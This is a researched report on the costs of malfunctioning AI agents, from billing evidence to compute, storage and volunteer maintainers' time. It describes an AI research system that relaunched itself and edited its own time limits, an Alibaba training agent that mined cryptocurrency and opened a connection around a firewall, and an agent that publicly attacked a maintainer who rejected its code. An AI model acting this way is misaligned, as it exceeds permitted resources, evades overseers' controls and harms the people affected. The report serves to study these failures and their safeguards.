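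Suppose 1,000 agents get stuck in loops. Of these, 900 cost their owners $20 each, 90 cost $500 each and ten cost $10,000 each, for an average of $163. Now suppose the owners publish one in 1,000 of the smallest losses, one in 100 of the middle ones and half of the largest. The average published loss is then about $7,400, 45 times the true average. These numbers are invented, but they show why an average of the published bills would be a very poor estimate of what a typical failure costs.

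Companies also have reasons to hide their largest losses. The public learned of Amazon's $1.8 million project from a newspaper that had seen internal discussions. TechSpot reports that Amazon objected to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples", and the examples may indeed be atypical. But nobody outside the company would have known about them without the newspaper report, so the published cases may leave out some of the most expensive failures as well as most of the cheap ones.

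Many of the people who retell these stories have something to sell. GetOnStack was developing deployment software, Kelly's company sells spending controls, Pixelfield is an agency that builds AI systems, and Anhaia's piece ends with an advertisement for a book on agents. This gives them a reason to repeat the largest figure available, and readers can mistake each repetition for a separate incident or independent confirmation. It doesn't make their advice wrong, and Kelly was more careful than most about the evidence for the DN42 bill.

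Established publications also make mistakes. In the article about Jenkins, Lichtenberg names Amazon as the company that spent $500 million in a month, but Axios, which first reported the story, did not name the company.

A screenshot of a bill isn't conclusive either. On 17 July 2026, a fault at AWS showed customers charges they did not owe. *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026) describes a user who normally paid about five cents a month for one storage folder, untouched since 2023, and saw a balance of $2.5 billion. The fault came two months after the DN42 incident, so it doesn't explain that bill. A receipt for the final payment and a log of what the agent did would together be much better evidence than a screenshot, but none of the incidents here comes with both.

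The last two rows of the table are bills with no known agent failure.

| Case | Task | Missing limit | Consumed | Duration | What ended or revealed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42, 2026 | index a network | spending, size and number of machines | $6,531.30, later $1,894 | about 24 hours | operator saw card charges | Lan Tian, with the operator's own figure |
| Four agents, 2025 | market research | iterations, spending | $47,000 reported, $25,658 itemised | 11 days | accounts differ | company's own story, via ZenML |
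| Maxio, 2026 | coding project | wallet refills | $1,000 | one weekend | Jenkins checked a dashboard | interview by Lichtenberg |
| Four-agent system, 2026 | files and model training | daily tokens | about 400 million input tokens | about 15 hours | developer checked a dashboard | *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* |
| Revision loop | improve its own work | number of revisions | $287 | until the budget ran out | token budget | comment in *The Hidden Cost of AI Agents* |
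| App business, 2026 | increase users and revenue | tokens | 320.7 million tokens, $447 loss | 24 hours | planned time limit | Bottleneck Labs |
| Stolen Bedrock keys | attackers' own use | spending on the account | $14,000 | one day | AWS bill | InfoQ |
| Amazon, 2026 | match authors to products | spending | $1.8 million | five months | staff noticed the overrun | Financial Times, via TechSpot |

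## Incidents in which agents used up computing capacity, storage or other people's time

When an agent fails, it can fill a disk or take up a volunteer's weekend while its operator's bill stays small. Billing data seldom shows these losses, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who watched their own systems and from the people who had to deal with the load. The best-known early case dates from August 2024.

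### Self-launching code and a terabyte of checkpoints

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that automates machine-learning research. Researchers at the company Sakana AI and the universities of Oxford and British Columbia built it from language models that propose an idea, edit code to test it, run the experiment and write a paper. A batch of about 50 ideas took around 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 graphics chips. Each finished paper cost about $10 to $15. Most of that went on model calls, because the researchers kept the experiments small.

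In one run, the system added a line to its experiment script that started the same script again. Each copy launched another, and the number of processes kept growing until a person stepped in. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which reproduces the edited code, describes the script as crashing. A cap on the number of processes would have stopped the growth. A limit on turns or tokens would not have, as with the background programs in the OpenClaw tests. A timeout might not have worked either, if it ended the first process and left the copies running.

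In another run, the system changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model being trained, after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The researchers don't give the size of each file, but 10,000 checkpoints of 100 megabytes each would come to a terabyte. This can happen without the run taking longer than planned, so a timeout could easily miss it.

Some experiments also ran past the time limit, and the system sometimes tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the code faster. The researchers report no extra computing time from these attempts, but the attempts support AWS's advice to enforce limits outside the agent's own loop.

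The researchers blamed "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated the system's code from the rest of the machine. They recommended running the system in a container and restricting its internet access and storage. However, its freedom to edit code had also helped them. They had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one set of experiments, and the system corrected the error in every successful run. An agent that could not edit code would have failed there, which is a reason to set limits the agent cannot change but let it edit the rest of the code.

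It is harder to establish what later versions changed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, lists limits for the version that starts from code templates: five experiments, four further attempts after errors, two hours per experiment and ten minutes for plotting. If each experiment can be attempted five times, at two hours per attempt, the experiments for one idea can take up to 50 hours. These settings restrict time and attempts but not storage, and the 2024 system already had time limits. *AI Finds A Way* describes the original setting as a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' admission in 2024.

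Other teams' research agents have more explicit limits. *CodeScientist* (2025) caps each attempt at $10 and six hours, with at most $1 of model calls and 90 minutes of execution in each round of debugging. These caps limited the team's 250 attempts to a total of $2,500 and 1,500 hours of running time. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes agents that conduct studies with human participants, the coding agent chooses its own timeout, up to a fixed maximum. The program also monitors storage continuously and enforces a hard limit. These two rules address the edited time limit and the terabyte of checkpoints, while still letting the agent give a slow statistical model more time.

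### Graphics chips diverted to mining

Extending a time limit served the experiment, but *Let It Flow* (2025) reports a stranger case from the development of ROME, a model that Alibaba's researchers designed for agents. They trained it partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The agent could run code on Alibaba's cloud servers while it worked.

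The agent diverted graphics chips from training to cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital coins. In one instance it also opened a connection to an outside machine that could bypass some of the company's firewall protection. The researchers began investigating after the firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like mining. They first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder. But the alerts returned irregularly over several runs, so they compared the alert times with the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools, and the logs showed that the agent had started the commands responsible.

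The researchers report that the mining took computing capacity away from training and raised costs. They do not say how many chips it used, how long it lasted or how much money it cost, so the loss could have been trivial or large. They also do not identify who would have received the coins.

Unlike a looping agent, which repeats steps in a task somebody gave it, a mining program serves no assigned task and, once started, can occupy the chips without another model call. Alibaba's agent software has a feature that detects loops, but it would find few repeated actions here. A dashboard of chip use could also mislead, since a training team expects its chips to be busy. Restricting which outside addresses the servers can reach is a more promising control. In this case, a security tool alerted the team rather than a cost report.

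The evidence about why the agent mined cryptocurrency is weak. The researchers say that neither the prompts nor the tasks called for mining, and they describe it as one of the "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use". That phrase could mean that the agent sought resources to help with its task, or only that training happened to reinforce an odd behaviour. The researchers publish no logs or experiments that would distinguish the two, though it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would help an agent repair software.

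It is also unclear which model did it. The account refers to reinforcement learning but appears in the part of the paper about preparing training data, for which the team ran agents built on several models. The alerts match the logs, so an agent was probably involved, but something it read or downloaded could have led it to start mining. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training. Neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to the site's questions, and no outside group appears to have checked the records.

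### Flat-price plans and who pays for continuous use

Alibaba owned the chips that its agent diverted, but with a flat-price subscription, the customer runs the agent and the provider pays for the extra computing. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max subscriptions. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic said that some of the "biggest Claude Code fans" were running the agent all day and all night, and that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means dollars at list prices, the usage was worth at least 100 times what the user paid, though providing it would have cost Anthropic less than the list price.

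Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. In an email quoted by VentureBeat, it told customers that continuous background use was "impacting system capacity for all". That use therefore affected the other subscribers too, by making the service slower or less reliable.

The statement describes overuse and does not mention agents stuck in loops. Anthropic called these uses "remarkable" and wanted to support them. But a flat price makes loops harder to notice, because an agent that repeats itself all weekend adds nothing to its owner's bill. The owner never gets a card charge like the one that alerted the operator in the DN42 case.

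The new limits were a poor safeguard against a single runaway agent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic told most users of its largest Max plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the model Sonnet 4, and 24 to 40 hours with the more expensive Opus 4. One agent using Sonnet could therefore loop for all 168 hours of the week without reaching the limit, while one using Opus would reach it within two days. The limits mainly constrained people who ran several agents at once.

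In April 2026 GitHub paused new sign-ups for the Pro, Pro+ and Student plans of its programming assistant, Copilot, and tightened their limits. Long sessions with several agents in parallel were using far more computing than the plans allowed for, and "a handful of requests" commonly cost more than the monthly price. GitHub had recently introduced a weekly cap on tokens for this reason. Willison (2026) notes in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* that Anthropic wavered on the same day over a $100-a-month price for Claude Code, and decided against it for the moment.

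A week later GitHub announced the end of Copilot's old pricing. GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a programming session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the difference in running costs. From 1 June, each plan would include credits equal to its price, which customers would spend on tokens at list prices. The table shows how many 50-step runs those credits would buy at the input costs in the earlier worked example, $14.75 per run at full price and $1.96 with caching.

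| Copilot plan | Monthly price and credits | Runs at full price | Runs with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Business, per user | $19 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Pro+ or Enterprise, per user | $39 | 2.6 | 20 |

Customers asked whether this would be enough. In response, GitHub added usage to Pro and Pro+ at the same price and created a Max plan for sustained heavy work. It began gradually reopening sign-ups in mid-June, according to its *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

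Usage-based billing shifts the cost of a loop back to the customer, who has a reason to limit it. Companies can pool their employees' credits, so 100 Business users share $1,900 a month. One agent looping at $50 an hour would use up that pool in 38 hours. The company decides in advance whether work then stops or continues at list prices. It can also set a budget for each user, which would keep one person's agent from using up everyone else's credits.

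### The load on GitHub

Agents have also increased the load on GitHub. In October 2025 the company began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had decided it needed to design for 30 times its current scale. GitHub (2026) says the main reason was a change in how people build software, and reports that work with agents had "accelerated sharply" since the second half of December. At their peak, developers and their agents were making 1.4 billion commits and merging 90 million pull requests, or proposed code changes, in a month. Each pull request an agent opens can set off tests, searches, notifications and database queries.

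This is good evidence that agents consume a host's capacity, but not that they malfunction, since most of the activity may be useful. In the same announcement, GitHub describes two recent incidents and blames neither on agents. One was a software fault that produced incorrect merges, and the other was an overload that GitHub attributes to a likely botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

GitHub's outage of 17 August lasted almost eight hours. According to *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026), traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it. Monthly commits had doubled since April to 2.9 billion. Agents probably contributed to that growth, but GitHub does not name them as the cause of the outage. A bug in ordinary client software caused a retry loop that sharply increased requests to an authentication service and slowed recovery (GitHub,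 2026). GitHub is now applying limits and budgets to retries between its own services, and the unbounded agent loops that Hou and colleagues describe need much the same remedy.

Claims that agents overload public websites have less support. Grant Slater, a developer at the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, told openDemocracy that the project was "at constant war" with scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. He assumes they collect training data for AI companies, which an ordinary program can do without an agent. The research archive arXiv also struggled with very high use of its data service in May 2026, but *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits* (Maltzan, 2026) gives no cause.

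### Reports and code for volunteers to review

Open-source maintainers attribute some of their extra work to agents. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. He estimated that each report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, 200 reports would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work, although a maintainer can presumably dismiss the worst ones sooner.

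Robinson infers AI's role partly from how many submitters can't answer questions about the flaws they report. Those submitters could be agents working on their own or people who have copied a chatbot's answer. Axios links the increase to OpenClaw, which lets almost anyone send an agent to search projects for bugs and submit the results. The clearest case is at Matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts. Its maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected an agent's submission because the project did not accept submissions from agents, and the agent reportedly published a blog post attacking him. The agent apologised the next day. Like the volunteers at DN42, Shambaugh had to spend time on an agent that somebody else was running.

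AutoGPT, a project that builds agents, had around 150 open pull requests in May. Agents, including Copilot and OpenClaw, had written a large share of them, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, which is based on an interview with the engineer Nicholas Tindle. The article doesn't give the number that came from malfunctioning agents. In most cases somebody probably wanted the agent to contribute and it did, so the waste comes from the poor quality of the work and from leaving the review to other people.

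Some of the best-known complaints are about AI-generated work in general, not only agents. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, ended its bug-report reward programme in January after estimating that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. InfoQ (2026) adds that the terminal program Ghostty banned AI-generated code and the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing all outside pull requests. Part of tldraw's problem came from its own maintainer, Steve Ruiz, whom RedMonk quotes as describing "AI doing both sides of the work". He had used AI to write brief descriptions of problems, and contributors gave these to their own AI tools, which produced code for problems that the first AI had invented.

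Some of this work is useful. An agent from the security company Aisle found three flaws this year in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relies on for encryption. A maintainer who refuses every automated report would miss findings like these, so it is better to filter the reports for quality if the project has the resources.

A limit on the sender's spending does little to protect the reviewer. If an agent needs a 50-step run to produce a report, a $100 cap allows between 6 and 51 reports at the input costs used above, and reviewing them could take from 12 to about 400 hours. The staged test in which a researcher's emails filled an agent's mailbox had the same imbalance, since sending an attachment took her almost no effort.

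Those who receive the submissions can limit them more directly. Stenberg reopened curl to security reports after a month but no longer pays for them, which removes one reason to send them in bulk. In February GitHub announced that maintainers would soon be able to delete unwanted pull requests. It was also considering requirements for submitting a contribution, such as a link to an existing description of the problem. Requiring a link would have done little for tldraw, because the faulty descriptions there came from the maintainer.
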